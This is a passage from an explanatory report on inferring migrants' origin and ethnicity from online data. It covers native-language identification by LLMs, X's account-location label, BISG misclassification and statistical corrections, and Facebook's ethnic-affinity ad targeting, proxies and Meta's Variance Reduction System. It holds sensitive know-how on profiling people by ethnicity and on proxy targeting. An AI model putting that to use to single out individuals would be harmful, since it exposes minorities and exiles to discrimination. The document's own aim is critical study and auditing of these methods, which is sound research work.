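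*Data Innovation in Demography, Migration and Human Mobility* (2022) cites a British study that combines digital traces with survey data. It treats both as imperfect measurements of the true number of migrants, which makes sense because surveys miss migrants too. All of these corrections work on groups, not on individual users.

### Traces of a first language

The language people post in is a poor guide to the number of migrants. *Immigrant community integration in world cities* looked for communities by the language of their tweets and found no Chinese community in Madrid or Barcelona, because fewer than 30 people with an identifiable home tweeted in Chinese in each city. The official count for 2016 was 54,599 Chinese citizens in Madrid province and 45,728 in Barcelona province.

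Many migrants write in the language of their new country, but their first language can still affect how they use it. Native-language identification is the task of guessing a writer's first language from text in a second one. Russian and Japanese have no articles, so their speakers may write "I bought car". A Spanish speaker may use "actually" to mean "currently", the meaning of *actualmente*, and a German speaker may write "I live here since 2019", because German uses the present tense there. One such error is weak evidence, so classifiers count thousands of small habits, such as a writer's choice of prepositions, spellings and word pairs, and compare them with those of writers whose first language is known.

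The standard test set for native language identification, TOEFL11, contains 12,100 essays from an English exam, 1,100 by native speakers of each of 11 languages, so random guessing is right 9% of the time. The best program in a 2013 competition scored 83.6%. *Native Language Identification with Large Language Models* (Zhang and Salle, 2023) reported 91.7% for GPT-4 without labelled examples. That model is now old, and its score on exam essays was already close to the maximum.

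A writer's first language is much easier to identify from an exam essay than from a social media post. Exam essays are a few hundred words long, on a set topic, and written by learners who can't look anything up. A post may be a dozen words that a spellchecker or an LLM has already corrected. Goldin, Rabinovich and Wintner (2018), in *Native Language Identification with User Generated Content*, tested older classifiers on fluent English comments from Reddit. Accuracy fell when the test comments came from different forums from those in the training data, because the classifiers had partly learned what people from each country talk about. The labels were also less certain, since they were based on the country users displayed next to their names. The 91.7% accuracy on exam essays therefore doesn't show how often an LLM would be right about Reddit users. A fair test would need posts whose writers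 had stated their first language.

Even a correct answer identifies a person's language, not their country of origin, and the writing of a Nigerian or Jamaican who grew up speaking English may show no sign of where they come from. Nadia went to school in Canada, so her English probably looks like anyone else's there.

### X's country label

In November 2025, X, formerly Twitter, began showing the country where it thinks each account is based. The country appears in a panel called "About this account", which anyone can open by clicking the joining date on a profile. The panel also shows how often the username has changed and, according to Hackread's *How To Hide Your Location on X (Twitter) by Switching to Region*, which country's app store the account is linked to.

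The label shows where an account operates, not where its owner comes from. Nadia and a colleague whose family has lived in Michigan for two centuries should both be labelled "United States". An American soldier stationed in Germany may be labelled "Germany". For Kim's method, X supplies the country of residence but not nationality.

#### Signals and errors

X infers the country from an account's IP addresses, the numbers that identify an internet connection and can usually be traced to a country. It combines many addresses over time, so one trip should not change the label. According to Android Central's *X's new 'transparent' location labels for accounts have people questioning everything* (2025), X updates the label on a delayed and randomised schedule to protect privacy. A virtual private network (VPN) can make the label wrong by sending a user's traffic through another country. X uses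 outside services to detect VPNs and adds a warning to accounts it suspects of using one.

X users can show a broad region rather than a country, such as South Asia instead of India, but they can't switch the location label off. Social Media Today reports that X exempts verified government accounts. Nikita Bier, X's head of product, said this was to prevent terrorist attacks on leaders. A rumour that the US Department of Homeland Security's account was run from Israel was false, because X had never displayed a location for the account.

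X also made real errors at the launch. Bier said that it had estimated some locations from an older, inaccurate database. X also showed the wrong country of creation for some old accounts, because their owners had used a VPN or a device that connected through another region's servers. Bier promised a fix within days and posted that after the next update "accuracy will be nearly 99.99%" (Fortune, 2025). Another Fortune (2025) article said that the claim could not be independently verified.

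An accuracy of 99.99% would mean one wrong label in 10,000 accounts. It is hard to see how X could know that, since it would need the true location of a large sample of users, including those who hide it. X's warnings also suggest a higher error rate among the accounts people are most likely to look up. In *Location transparency reduces activity by accounts misrepresenting their location on X* (Chuai, Renault and colleagues, 2026), accounts that claimed to be American but that X placed abroad were 27 percentage points more likely than other accounts to carry the VPN warning, so X doubted the location of more than a quarter of them.

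#### Impostor accounts

The argument for the label is that it exposes people who pretend to be local. Within days, users found that accounts of supposed Trump-supporting women were based in Thailand, and that an Ivanka Trump fan page seemed to be connected through Nigeria's app store (Axios, 2025). Fortune found no evidence that foreign governments were behind the exposed accounts. Such operations do exist, and in October 2026 X suspended 13,000 accounts allegedly linked to Iran, China and Russia (Sunil, 2026).

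Chuai and colleagues provide the best evidence of the label's effects. They took the profiles from three datasets built before the launch, so nobody could have edited their stated location in response to it. They chose 8,200 accounts that claimed a US location and mentioned US politics, half of which X placed in the United States and half elsewhere. They compared how the two halves changed between the seven weeks before the launch and the fourteen weeks after.

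After the label's launch, the accounts that X placed abroad posted 13.1% less than they would have if they had followed the same trend as the other accounts. Before the launch, they had posted more scams, more about cryptocurrency and more misleading content than the others, but they did not lean further left or right. Many of them therefore look more like fraudsters than political agents. Their posts got about as much attention on average as before, perhaps because readers have to open the profile to see the label.

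| Where X placed the account | Accounts | Change in activity |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 915 | −29.2% |
| Asia | 1,069 | −24.4% |
| Australia and Oceania | 139 | −6.6% (could be chance) |
| South America | 254 | −4.7% (could be chance) |
| North America outside the US | 644 | −4.4% |
| Europe | 1,079 | −1.0% (could be chance) |

Chuai and colleagues argue that the pattern suggests the label mainly restrained people who were lying, because an American is more likely to have really moved to Canada or Europe than to Africa or Asia. That is plausible, but users whom X placed in Nigeria may also have had more reason to expect abuse. When the Chinese platform Weibo began showing users' locations, replies that insulted people for their region increased. In the X study, replies that pointed out a mismatch became more common but stayed rare. Some of the drop may also come from suspensions, since X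 had suspended 125 of the accounts it placed abroad and only 14 of the others.

The researchers warn that a mismatch doesn't prove deception. It can also occur when an American moves to Lisbon and never updates her profile, or when a person in Ohio uses a VPN that runs through Sweden. They recommend that platforms treat a mismatch only as a sign of possible risk, explain how uncertain the labels are and let users contest them.

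#### Objections and present state

In *X's Location Disclosure Undermines User Safety* (2025), Human Rights Watch objects that X published people's locations without meaningful consent or a way to opt out. The group is most concerned about journalists and activists who have fled their countries, because some governments pursue critics abroad. A label that places an anonymous critic in a small country narrows the search for them, and the VPN warning reveals the use of a common protection. The group also says X had not stated whether it had assessed the human rights risks before launch. It wants X to turn the label off or let users hide it.

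Exiles and impostors both hide their location, and the location label does not distinguish between them. Letting everyone opt out would protect exiles, but impostors would be the first to do so. Showing a region instead of a country is a compromise, and how well it works depends on the region. "South Asia" covers nearly two billion people, but it would not reassure someone whose government already suspects they live in a neighbouring country.

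The label was still in place in late October 2026. X offers no way to filter posts by country, according to TechyGeeksHome's *How to Block or Hide X (Twitter) Accounts by Country* (2026). TechyGeeksHome's *Country Filter for X* (2026) describes the blog's free browser extension, which reads the label and hides posts and replies from any country or region the user picks. Someone who uses it to avoid Nigerians will still see posts by a Nigerian student in Texas, but not those by an American aid worker in Lagos.

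## Who is misclassified, and what the errors do to results

Every method described so far gives some people the wrong label, and some groups get far more wrong labels than others. Golder, Stevens and colleagues (2022), in *Methods to Establish Race or Ethnicity of Twitter Users*, reviewed 67 studies that labelled Twitter users by race or ethnicity. Their search ended in May 2021, before anyone used LLMs for the task, so the accuracy figures are out of date, but the review is still a useful record of how carefully researchers check their labels.

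| Method | Studies |
|---|---|
| Programs trained for the purpose | 24 |
| Ready-made software, such as Face++ | 17 |
| Census tables of surnames or places | 14 |
| People reading profiles by hand | 12 |

Only 45 of the 67 studies measured performance. Accuracy ranged from 45% to 93% and was much lower for people of colour. One name classifier correctly identified 94% of White users but only 33% of Black users. Human coders were also less accurate for some groups. In a study that compared their labels with census data, they were right about 90% of the time for Black and White users and 45% to 60% of the time for Hispanic or Asian users. They did well on Black users mainly because those users were more likely to state their ethnicity.

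The range from 45% to 93% can't be used to rank the methods, because the studies used different categories, measures and reference labels. Sixty used four groups or fewer, and twelve of those used only two, which makes the task much easier. Some studies reported the software's own confidence instead of testing its accuracy. Four studies that used Face++ on the same data reported an average confidence of about 86%. When one of the teams checked 100 pictures by hand, the software had classified 79 correctly.

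### Errors within a group

Lockhart, King and Munsch (2023), in *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition*, compared guesses based on names with people's own answers. They emailed 139,882 authors of articles in sociology, economics and communication, and 19,924 (14%) took the survey. The researchers then ran the authors' published names through four programs that guess ethnicity.

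The programs were right between 47% and 86% of the time by a generous measure. The researchers counted a guess as correct if it named either of the two groups a person had ticked, and they left out names for which a program gave no answer.

The best program, predictrace, had an overall error rate of 14%. Its error rate was below 10% for White, Chinese, Korean and Vietnamese authors, but between 55% and 80% for Black, Middle Eastern or North African, and Filipino authors, and for those who described themselves as "Other". The overall rate is low because 13,508 of the authors were White and only 536 were Black. The error rate for Asian authors as a whole was also below 10%, so a researcher who checked only that figure would miss the high error rate for Filipinos, many of whom have Spanish surnames.

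The errors also varied within groups. The program recognised Black authors more often if a parent had a PhD than if neither parent had gone to college. The pattern was reversed among Indian authors. Lockhart and colleagues suggest that highly educated Black parents may give their children more distinctive names, or that Black scholars with distinctive names may find it harder to succeed without academic parents. The survey data are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

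Surname changes also add errors, especially for women. Among authors whose ethnicity the program misclassified, 15% of the women had published under another surname, compared with 7% of the men.

This variation makes errors hard to correct. The study of scientific authors described earlier adjusts for the high rate at which programs miss Black authors. Lockhart and colleagues object that the adjustment assumes programs miss all Black authors at the same rate.

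Suppose a field has 1,000 Black scholars, half with a parent who has a PhD and half from families with no graduates. A program correctly identifies 250 of the first group and 150 of the second, or 400 in all. Multiplying every count by 2.5 gives the right total of 1,000, but it also gives 625 scholars from academic families and 375 from the others, when there are 500 of each. Anyone studying class among Black academics would then find a difference created by the program's errors. For Indian scholars, an adjustment for parental education would need to go in the opposite direction.

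### Minorities in wealthy neighbourhoods

BISG makes a more predictable mistake by labeling Black people in richer areas as White. Argyle and Barber (2024), in *Misclassification and Bias in Predictions of Individual Ethnicity from Administrative Records*, ran it on the 2018 voter files of Florida and North Carolina, using surname, census tract and political party. The overall error rate was about 15% in both states. The table gives the percentage of each group that BISG misclassified.

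| Group | Florida | North Carolina |
|---|---|---|
| White | 6.7 | 6.9 |
| Black | 33.5 | 34.1 |
| Hispanic | 15.1 | 23.7 |
| Asian | 47.5 | 34.0 |
| Other | 99.7 | 99.4 |

Among Black voters, the error rate rose steeply with neighbourhood income, from close to 50% in tracts with a median income of $50,000 to $60,000 to nearly 100% in the richest tracts. The reverse was true for White voters, with most errors in the poorest areas. For surnames that both groups share, BISG relies on the neighbourhood, so it misclassifies people whose race differs from that of most of their neighbours. Income mattered less for Hispanic and Asian voters, whose surnames are more distinctive.

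These errors can badly distort a study of politics or wealth. The table compares results for North Carolina.

| | Self-reported ethnicity | BISG labels |
|---|---|---|
| Black voters: median income of their neighbourhood | $48,435 | $41,193 |
| Black share of campaign donors | 12.3% | 8.8% |
| Black turnout in 2016 | 58.6% | 38.7% |
| White turnout in 2016 | 62.9% | 69.1% |

The true turnout gap between White and Black citizens was about 4 points, but the gap calculated using BISG was 30. Following the usual practice, Argyle and Barber divided the number of voters in each group, taken from the voter file, by the census estimate of eligible citizens in that group. When BISG labels a Black voter White, that voter is counted in the White total instead of the Black one, but the number of eligible citizens in each group stays the same. Black turnout therefore comes out too low and White turnout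 too high.

Their remedy is a second model that combines the BISG probabilities with the voter's age, sex, party and donations and data on the neighbourhood. They trained it on Florida voters and gave extra weight to small groups. In North Carolina, which was not in the training data, the model cut the share of Black voters with a wrong label from 34.1% to 27.1% and put Black turnout at 55.5%, much closer to the true figure. But the error rate for White voters rose from 6.9% to 8.3%. Researchers working with social media accounts would struggle to copy this, since few have a large sample of users who have stated their ethnicity, let alone their party and donations.

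An LLM can ignore the neighbourhood when the name is informative enough. Dasanaike measured the increase in the odds that a classifier labels a Black voter White for each extra $10,000 in the median income of the voter's zip code. The table converts those results to percentages.

| State | BISG | Gemini 3.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina | 30% | 15% |
| Alabama | 22% | 9% |
| North Carolina | 18% | 7% |
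| Florida | 9% | 11% |

Gemini roughly halved BISG's bias in three states but did not reduce it in Florida, where BISG's bias was already small. GPT-4o labelled fewer voters correctly than Gemini, the most accurate model, but its errors for Black voters in Florida and North Carolina combined were only half as strongly related to income as Gemini's.

LLMs did not reduce the income bias for Hispanic voters. In Alabama, misclassification increased by 13% per $10,000 of income with BISG and by 15% with Gemini. Hispanic voters whose names sound White tend to live in richer areas, so a method based only on names would produce the same bias. For Asian voters the reduction was negligible, because BISG can usually identify them from their names without using the neighbourhood.

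### People the categories leave out

A classifier can't assign people to a group that is not among its categories. Wood-Doughty, Smith and colleagues (2017), in *How Does Twitter User Behavior Vary Across Demographic Groups?*, studied 820,000 users with four classifiers, none of which could label anyone Native American or Pacific Islander. The researchers knew of almost no work on identifying members of these groups on Twitter.

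Adding a category doesn't solve the problem. The BISG model that Argyle and Barber tested had an "Other" category, but it missed more than 99% of the voters who belonged there, because a small mixed category with no typical surnames is almost never the most likely one for any individual. Their improved model still missed 95% of these voters in Florida and 99% in North Carolina.

Published accuracy figures often exclude people who don't fit the categories being predicted. Dong, Schein and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing discretization-induced bias in demographic prediction*, tested a commercial voter file against self-reports in North Carolina but left out 138,541 voters who had ticked "Other". Dasanaike's main samples contain only White, Black, Hispanic and Asian voters. Lockhart and colleagues set aside the 5.9% of respondents who described their ethnicity in their own words. These choices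 are reasonable, since an answer with no matching category is hard to score. But real platforms have users who fit none of the categories, and the results don't cover them.

The usual tests are also little help in judging how well programs classify people of mixed ethnicity. Lockhart and colleagues' generous scoring counts a woman who ticks both "Black" and "White" as correctly classified whether the program answers Black or White. Most single-label tests have the opposite problem, because the answer key lists her as only one of the two and a sensible guess can count as a mistake.

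LLMs can handle longer lists of groups, but they often miss small ones. The Yezidis are 1.2% of Armenia's population. Gemini estimated their share at 1.0% from the names on the voter roll, while the other four models Dasanaike tested estimated between 0 and 0.2%. Buddhists are 0.7% of India's population, and all five models estimated 0.2%. That error is only half a percentage point, but it leaves out more than two-thirds of the group.

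People who post little are also hard to classify, whatever their ethnicity. In the 2017 Twitter study, 91% of the users labelled Asian had set a time zone on their profile, compared with 38% of all users. The researchers could not tell whether Asian users shared more about themselves or the classifiers recognised only those who shared a lot. If the classifiers did, the study describes the most open members of the group. Those classifiers are long out of date, but an LLM also depends on what a user has chosen to share.

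### Rare groups in a large population

Because precision falls as a group gets rarer, counting labels can badly overstate the size of a small group. Suppose 2% of a platform's 1,000,000 accounts belong to a group, and a classifier correctly labels 90% of them but also wrongly labels 5% of everyone else. It would label 67,000 accounts as members, 18,000 correctly and 49,000 wrongly, when the group has only 20,000.

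| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 18,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Everyone else | 49,000 | 931,000 | 980,000 |
| Total | 67,000 | 933,000 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is 18,000 / 67,000, or 27%. Counting the flags puts the group at 6.7% of users, more than three times its real size.

The estimate of the group's size can be repaired if the error rates are known. If f is the share of outsiders wrongly flagged, then:

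flagged share = recall × true share + f × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives:

true share = (flagged share − f) / (recall − f)

Here that gives (0.067 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.02, which is correct. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

The formula repairs only the total, and doesn't show which 18,000 of the 67,000 flagged accounts are the right ones.

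The corrected estimate also depends heavily on f, the share of outsiders wrongly flagged. Suppose f was 5% in testing but is 6% on the platform, perhaps because users there write differently. The classifier will then flag 76,800 accounts, and the formula, still using 5%, will put the group at 3.2%. If the platform rate is 3% instead, the classifier will flag 47,400 accounts and the formula will return −0.3%. A researcher would know that a negative share is wrong, but would have no obvious reason to doubt 3.2%.

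Even a fair test may not measure f precisely enough. If the researcher estimated the 5% from a random sample of 1,000 outsiders, the margin of sampling error is about 1.4 points either way, so the estimate for the group could fall anywhere from about 0.4% to 3.6%. For a group this small, most of the effort should go into testing people outside it rather than collecting labelled examples of members.

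The formula is useless when recall is close to f, because the classifier then flags members and outsiders at nearly the same rate and the formula divides by almost zero. It also fails when error rates differ between the populations being compared. BISG misses more Black people in rich areas than in poor ones, so applying one pair of error rates to both would make the rich areas look Whiter than they are. With several groups, a researcher needs to know how often the classifier mistakes each group for each of the others.

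### Counting top guesses or adding up probabilities

For Florida's voters, as described earlier, adding up BISG's probabilities gave more accurate group totals than counting each voter's most likely label. If 1,000 users each have a 70% chance of being White and a 30% chance of being Black, counting the most likely labels gives no Black users, while adding up the probabilities gives 300.

Counting each person's most likely group therefore favours whichever group is largest locally, which in most of the United States means White people. Dong and colleagues examined a commercial file of 262 million American voters that gives both a probability and a label. In 48 of the 50 states, counting by label gave fewer people of colour than counting by probability. Hawaii was one of the exceptions. Its largest group in the file is Asian, and the labels overcounted Asian voters there. They also overcounted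 Black voters, the largest group in Washington, DC.

Adding up probabilities avoids that bias but keeps any errors in the probabilities. For North Carolina, Dong and colleagues could compare both totals with what voters had reported.

| Group | Adding up probabilities | Counting top guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 16% too low | 28% too low |
| Asian | 11% too high | 20% too low |
| Native American | 64% too high | 33% too low |

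For Native American voters, adding up the probabilities gave the less accurate total. The true number of Native American voters probably lies between the two estimates, but a researcher in a state without self-reports would not know where.

BISG's probabilities are likely to be less accurate on a social network, because they come from a census of the whole country. Suppose 70 of every 100 people with a certain surname are White and 30 are Black, but Black people with this surname are twice as likely to use the platform. The accounts will then be 46% Black, but adding up the census probabilities will still give 30%. Assigning each account to its most likely group would give zero, so adding probabilities is more accurate here, but neither method accounts for the difference in who joins.

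Some tasks, such as choosing which voters to contact, need one label per person. Dong and colleagues compared four ways of assigning labels in North Carolina. The last column is the sum of the absolute errors in each group's share of the voters.

| Rule | Correct labels | Total error in group shares |
|---|---|---|
| Likeliest group | 84.4% | 15.0 points |
| Likeliest group, if at least 80% probable | 92.8% of those labelled | 35.2 points |
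| Random draw, weighted by the probabilities | 77.6% | 7.4 points |
| Labels chosen so that totals match the probabilities | 84.1% | 7.4 points |

Requiring 80% confidence gives labels that are usually right, but it leaves 32% of voters unlabelled. Those voters are disproportionately from minorities, so this rule's estimates of group shares are the worst of the four. The last rule seems the best choice here. It picks labels for everyone together and switches the closest calls to the under-represented groups until the totals agree, which lowers accuracy by only 0.3 points. The remaining error of 7.4 points comes from the probabilities, and no labelling rule can remove it without outside information.

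### What happens to gaps between groups

Most researchers want to compare groups as well as count them, and wrong labels tend to make groups look more alike. In the example with 1,000,000 accounts, suppose 40% of the group's members and 10% of everyone else support some policy, a gap of 30 points. Because 73% of the flagged accounts belong to outsiders, support is about 18% among flagged accounts and 10% among the rest, so the measured gap is 8 points.

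Chasalow and colleagues prove a general version of this for two groups living in the same place:

measured gap = true gap × (1 − a − b)

Here a is the share of people labelled as members who are actually non-members, and b is the share of people labelled as non-members who are actually members. In the example a is 0.731 and b is 0.002, which gives 30 × 0.267 = 8. The formula assumes that, among people of the same group who live in the same place, a person's name is unrelated to the outcome. It holds even if the probabilities behind the labels are exactly right.

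Comparing people across places can push the error the other way. In Argyle and Barber's data, the real difference between the median neighbourhood incomes of White and Black voters was about $13,600, but with BISG labels it appeared to be $21,100. BISG mostly found the Black voters who lived in heavily Black areas, which tend to be poorer. *Fairness Under Unawareness*, a 2018 analysis of how to measure gaps in loan approvals, notes that earlier studies also found that hard BISG labels overstated gaps. It proposes weighting each applicant by their probability of belonging to each group instead, but this understated the gap in its own data.

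Weighting by probabilities can hide a real difference between groups even when every probability is correct. Suppose a classifier can't tell apart 100 voters who share a surname and a neighbourhood. Half are Black and half are White, and 90% of the Black voters and 30% of the White voters are registered Democrats. Weighting counts each voter as half Black and half White, so both groups appear to be 60% Democrats and the real gap of 60 points disappears.

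Dasanaike measured three gaps, in percentage points, between Black and White voters in North Carolina. A positive figure means the share was higher among Black voters. BIRDiE is a statistical correction for BISG. The version tested assumes that, among people of the same ethnicity, the outcome is unrelated to name and address.

| Outcome | True gap | BISG | BISG with BIRDiE | Gemini 3.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
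| Registered Democrat | 58.3 | 17.4 | 61.1 | 40.5 |
| Lives in a higher-income area | −15.8 | −7.5 | −26.7 | −14.9 |
| Votes in most general elections | −2.3 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 0.4 |

BIRDiE worked well for party registration, where its assumption is reasonable, but badly for neighbourhood income, which depends on address. Gemini came closest on income but still missed almost a third of the gap in party registration. Over three minority groups and two states, Gemini's average error was 1.9 points for voting, 2.4 for income and 10.8 for party, compared with 4.1, 7.2 and 22.7 for BISG alone.

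These results seem to contradict Argyle and Barber's, since BISG shrinks the income gap in Dasanaike's data but widened it in theirs. Dasanaike's standard BISG uses counties instead of census tracts, so it depends less on very local segregation, and the sample has equal numbers from each group. Either difference could explain the reversal. The turnout results differ because Dasanaike compares voting rates among registered voters who have been given a label, so mistakes mix the groups together, whereas Argyle and Barber divided by census totals. Researchers therefore can't assume that BISG always overstates or always understates gaps.

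A margin of error does not reliably cover these mistakes. Dasanaike trained a simple classifier on labels from an LLM, drew 500 complete sets of ethnicities from its probabilities, and calculated each gap in every set. The spread of the results gave an interval around each estimate, which should contain the true gap nearly every time. The intervals contained the true gap for 5 of the 12 gaps in voting and income, and for none of the 6 gaps in party registration.

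The draws reflect uncertainty about which people belong to which group, assuming the classifier's probabilities are accurate for everyone. They don't capture the error that comes from giving Black Democrats and Black Republicans with the same name the same probability. The classifier was well calibrated overall (its 70% guesses were right about 70% of the time) and much better calibrated than BISG, but its estimates of the party gaps were still off by an average of 24.5 points, with a standard error of only 1.8.

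## Advertising, and audits that use the same inference

Until August 2020, advertisers could use Facebook's guesses about users' ethnicity to choose who saw their ads. Facebook assigned some American users an "ethnic affinity", later renamed "multicultural affinity", based on the pages and posts they had liked or engaged with, without asking them their race. The affinities were African American, Hispanic and Asian American. Advertisers could exclude users with any of these labels, but they could not exclude White users this way because there was no White affinity.

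In 2016 the non-profit newsroom ProPublica bought an ad aimed at house hunters that excluded everyone with any of the three affinities. Facebook accepted it, although US law bans racial discrimination in housing ads. The story, which also appeared as Pacific Standard's *Facebook Is Letting Advertisers Exclude Users by Race*, contrasts this with the New York Times, which uses a program to flag housing ads with phrases such as "near churches" and has staff review them before they run. Two weeks later Facebook promised to stop advertisers using ethnicity to target or hide ads for housing, jobs and credit, according to *Facebook tweaks race-based ad targeting policy* (2016). A year after its first test, ProPublica (2017) found that Facebook was still accepting discriminatory housing ads.

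The labels were often wrong about ethnicity. *Facebook Algorithms and Personal Data* (Hitlin and Rainie, 2019), a Pew Research Center survey, reports that Facebook had assigned a multicultural affinity to 21% of users. Of these, 60% said they felt an affinity for the group and 57% said they belonged to it. As a guess about ethnicity, the label therefore had a precision of about 57%. Its recall was probably lower. If a third of American users belonged to one of the three groups, the label correctly identified 0.21 × 0.57 / 0.33, or about 36% of them, so a landlord who illegally excluded all three affinities would still have shown the ad to most members of those groups.

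Facebook removed the options in stages. Sapiezynski, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Use of Proxies in Political Ad Targeting*, list the changes.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| February 2017 | Facebook sets out to reject housing, job and credit ads that use multicultural affinity |
| April 2018 | Advertisers lose thousands of categories they could use to exclude people |
| August 2018 | Facebook removes 5,000 more targeting options |
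| March 2019 | A settlement with civil rights groups ends targeting by ethnic affinity, age or gender for housing, job and credit ads |
| August 2020 | Facebook removes the multicultural affinity labels for all ads |
| January 2022 | Facebook, now owned by the renamed Meta, removes options that refer to causes, organisations or public figures related to race or ethnicity |
| March 2024 | Meta removes more options on sensitive topics |

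### Proxies and uploaded lists

An advertiser who can't select Black users can still select people interested in something that is popular mainly with Black users. Sapiezynski and colleagues measured how well such proxies work. They took voter records from seven Southern states that record race, drew two million White, two million Black and two million Hispanic voters, and uploaded each list to Facebook as a separate audience. Facebook's advertising tool then estimated how many people in each audience had a given interest. The researchers turned these estimates into a skew score:

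skew = (share of White users with the interest − share of Black users with it) / (sum of the two shares)

The score runs from −1, when only Black users have the interest, to 1, when only White users do. A score of −0.88 means the interest is about 16 times as common among Black users as among White users (1.88 / 0.12).

The researchers then collected the targeting data of all 22,479 accounts that ran political ads in the US in the month before the 2022 midterm elections. The table shows some of the interests those accounts spent the most on.

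| Interest | Spending on ads that used it | Skew | How common it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Shade Room (celebrity news) | $1.2 million, to include | −0.88 | 16 times as common among Black users |
| *Black-ish* (sitcom) | $1.3 million, to include | −0.69 | 5.5 times as common among Black users |
| African-American literature | $1.5 million, to include | −0.63 | 4.4 times as common among Black users |
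| Kid Rock (musician) | $3.7 million, to exclude | 0.43 | 2.5 times as common among White users |

Facebook's interest category for African-American literature is a weaker proxy for being Black than the one for The Shade Room, which covers celebrity news. Suppose an area has five White users for every Black user. Among the Black and White users interested in The Shade Room, about 76% would be Black (odds of 16 to 5), compared with about 47% for African-American literature. Removing options because of their names therefore leaves some of the best proxies in place. A proxy can also work for an advertiser when the listed interest is wrong. Facebook listed many Black users as interested in the 1985 film *The Breakfast Club*, probably because it had confused the film with a radio show of the same name.

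Most interests are poor proxies, since whatever is popular with White users is usually popular with Black users too. The data also doesn't show what advertisers intended. CA Black Power Network used The Shade Room to reach its own community, while in 2016 the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company, used interests such as "Malcolm X" in a campaign to lower Black turnout. Sapiezynski and colleagues expect that housing and job advertisers use proxies as well, but Facebook publishes targeting data only for political ads, so this remains a guess. The interests are from 2022, and Meta may have removed some of them since.

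Advertisers can target people more directly by uploading a list of names and addresses, which Facebook matches to accounts. If the list comes from a voter file that records race, the advertiser can sort people by self-reported ethnicity without using any ethnicity label from Facebook. Matching misses many people. For a list of two million Republicans, Facebook estimated that it could reach 903,884 in a week.

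### Skewed delivery without labels

An ad can also reach one ethnic group much more than another when the advertiser has not asked for that and the platform has no label to go by. An ad's budget rarely covers everyone in its target audience, so the platform chooses who sees it, through an auction that takes place each time a user reaches a space for an ad. Meta scores each competing ad roughly like this:

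total value = bid × predicted chance that the user will act + quality score

Suppose an ad for a hair product bids $1 and has a quality score of zero, and its strongest rival scores 0.015. For users who have clicked on similar ads, Meta predicts a 2% chance of a click, so the ad scores 0.02 and wins. For everyone else it predicts 1%, and the ad loses. Only the first group sees the ad, although their predicted interest is just twice as high. If 60% of Black users and 30% of White users have clicked on similar ads, and the audience has equal numbers of each, two-thirds of the people who see the ad will be Black. Competition can have the same effect, because people whom many advertisers want cost more to reach. Corpus and Koenecke (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, mention a Californian campaign for a food benefit that consistently reached too few Spanish speakers.

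*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) measured the skew with six real ads, for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services. Each audience was a list of 30,000 North Carolina voters, half Black and half White. Meta doesn't tell advertisers the race of the people who saw an ad, but it does report their television market area. The researchers took the Black voters from some areas and the White voters from others, so that a viewer's area revealed their race. Each ad ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20, and the team repeated each test on three separate audiences.

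Fewer of the Black voters matched a Facebook or Instagram account, so an evenly delivered ad would have had about 42% Black viewers. The hair product ad's viewers were 60% to 65% Black. All 18 tests of race, including those with the university and insurance ads, were off by more than 10 percentage points. The researchers did not repeat the tests with the areas swapped, so some of the gap could come from differences between the areas, but earlier work that did swap them got similar results.

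Meta (2023) accepts that people's interests and activity can affect which groups see an ad even after it has removed targeting options, so deleting the affinity labels could not have solved this problem.

### Meta's Variance Reduction System

In June 2022 the Justice Department sued Meta over its housing ads, alleging both that it deliberately classified users by protected characteristics and that its algorithms affected groups differently. The two sides settled within days. Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum, and agreed to build what it calls the Variance Reduction System (VRS), which uses BISG to estimate whether an ad is reaching ethnic groups evenly and changes the ad's bids if it isn't. Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*, Meta's own account, describe how it works:

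1. The advertiser declares that the ad is for housing. Meta later extended the system to job and credit ads.
2. Meta takes the people who fit the ad's targeting and calculates each group's share of all the ads those people saw in the past 30 days. This is the eligible share.
3. As people see the ad, the system collects their surnames and zip codes in a batch. Once the batch is large enough, a separate tool runs BISG on it, adds random noise and returns only the totals for four groups: Black, Hispanic, White and Other.
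4. The system compares each group's share of the ad's views with its eligible share.
5. Before each later auction, a program receives the direction of each group's gap and a numerical summary of the user's activity, which leaves out race and gender. It then raises or lowers the ad's bid.

The measure of unevenness, which Meta calls variance, is half the sum of the gaps:

variance = ½ × Σ |eligible share − delivered share|

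Suppose the eligible shares are 15% Black, 20% Hispanic, 55% White and 10% Other, and the delivered shares are 25%, 20%, 45% and 10%. The variance is ½ × (10 + 0 + 10 + 0) = 10%, which is the share of views that would have to move from one group to another for the delivered shares to match the eligible shares. The settlement required a variance by race of no more than 10% for 81% of housing ads with at least 1,000 views.

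The program in step 5 is never given any individual's race, but it learns to act as if it were. In training, it gets a higher reward for a batch of views when more of them went to groups the ad had under-served. It can only raise that reward by learning which patterns of activity are typical of those groups. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) similarly argues that if the system meets its goal, the effect is the same as using race and gender directly. That seems right, and it is hard to see how anyone could even out delivery by race otherwise. The design does avoid storing an ethnic label for each user.

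#### What the noise costs

The noise in step 3 provides differential privacy, a guarantee that adding or removing one person's data would barely change the likely result. Its size is:

σ² = 2 ln(1.25/δ) / ε²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, ε sets how much one person's data can affect the result, and δ is a small allowance for the guarantee to fail. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, σ is about 10 views per batch. Each batch gets its own noise, so an ad with 1,000 views in ten batches would have a total noise of about 10 × √10, or 31 views, which is 3 percentage points on a group's share. For an ad with 300 views in three batches it would be nearly 6 points, which is a lot for a system that has to meet a 10% limit.

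These values of ε and δ are only an example, because Meta has not published its ε or batch size. Imana and colleagues object that this makes the system hard to audit, because Meta could attribute any discrepancy to noise. They also doubt that the secrecy achieves much, since anyone who knows a person's surname and zip code can calculate the BISG estimate.

#### What BISG hides

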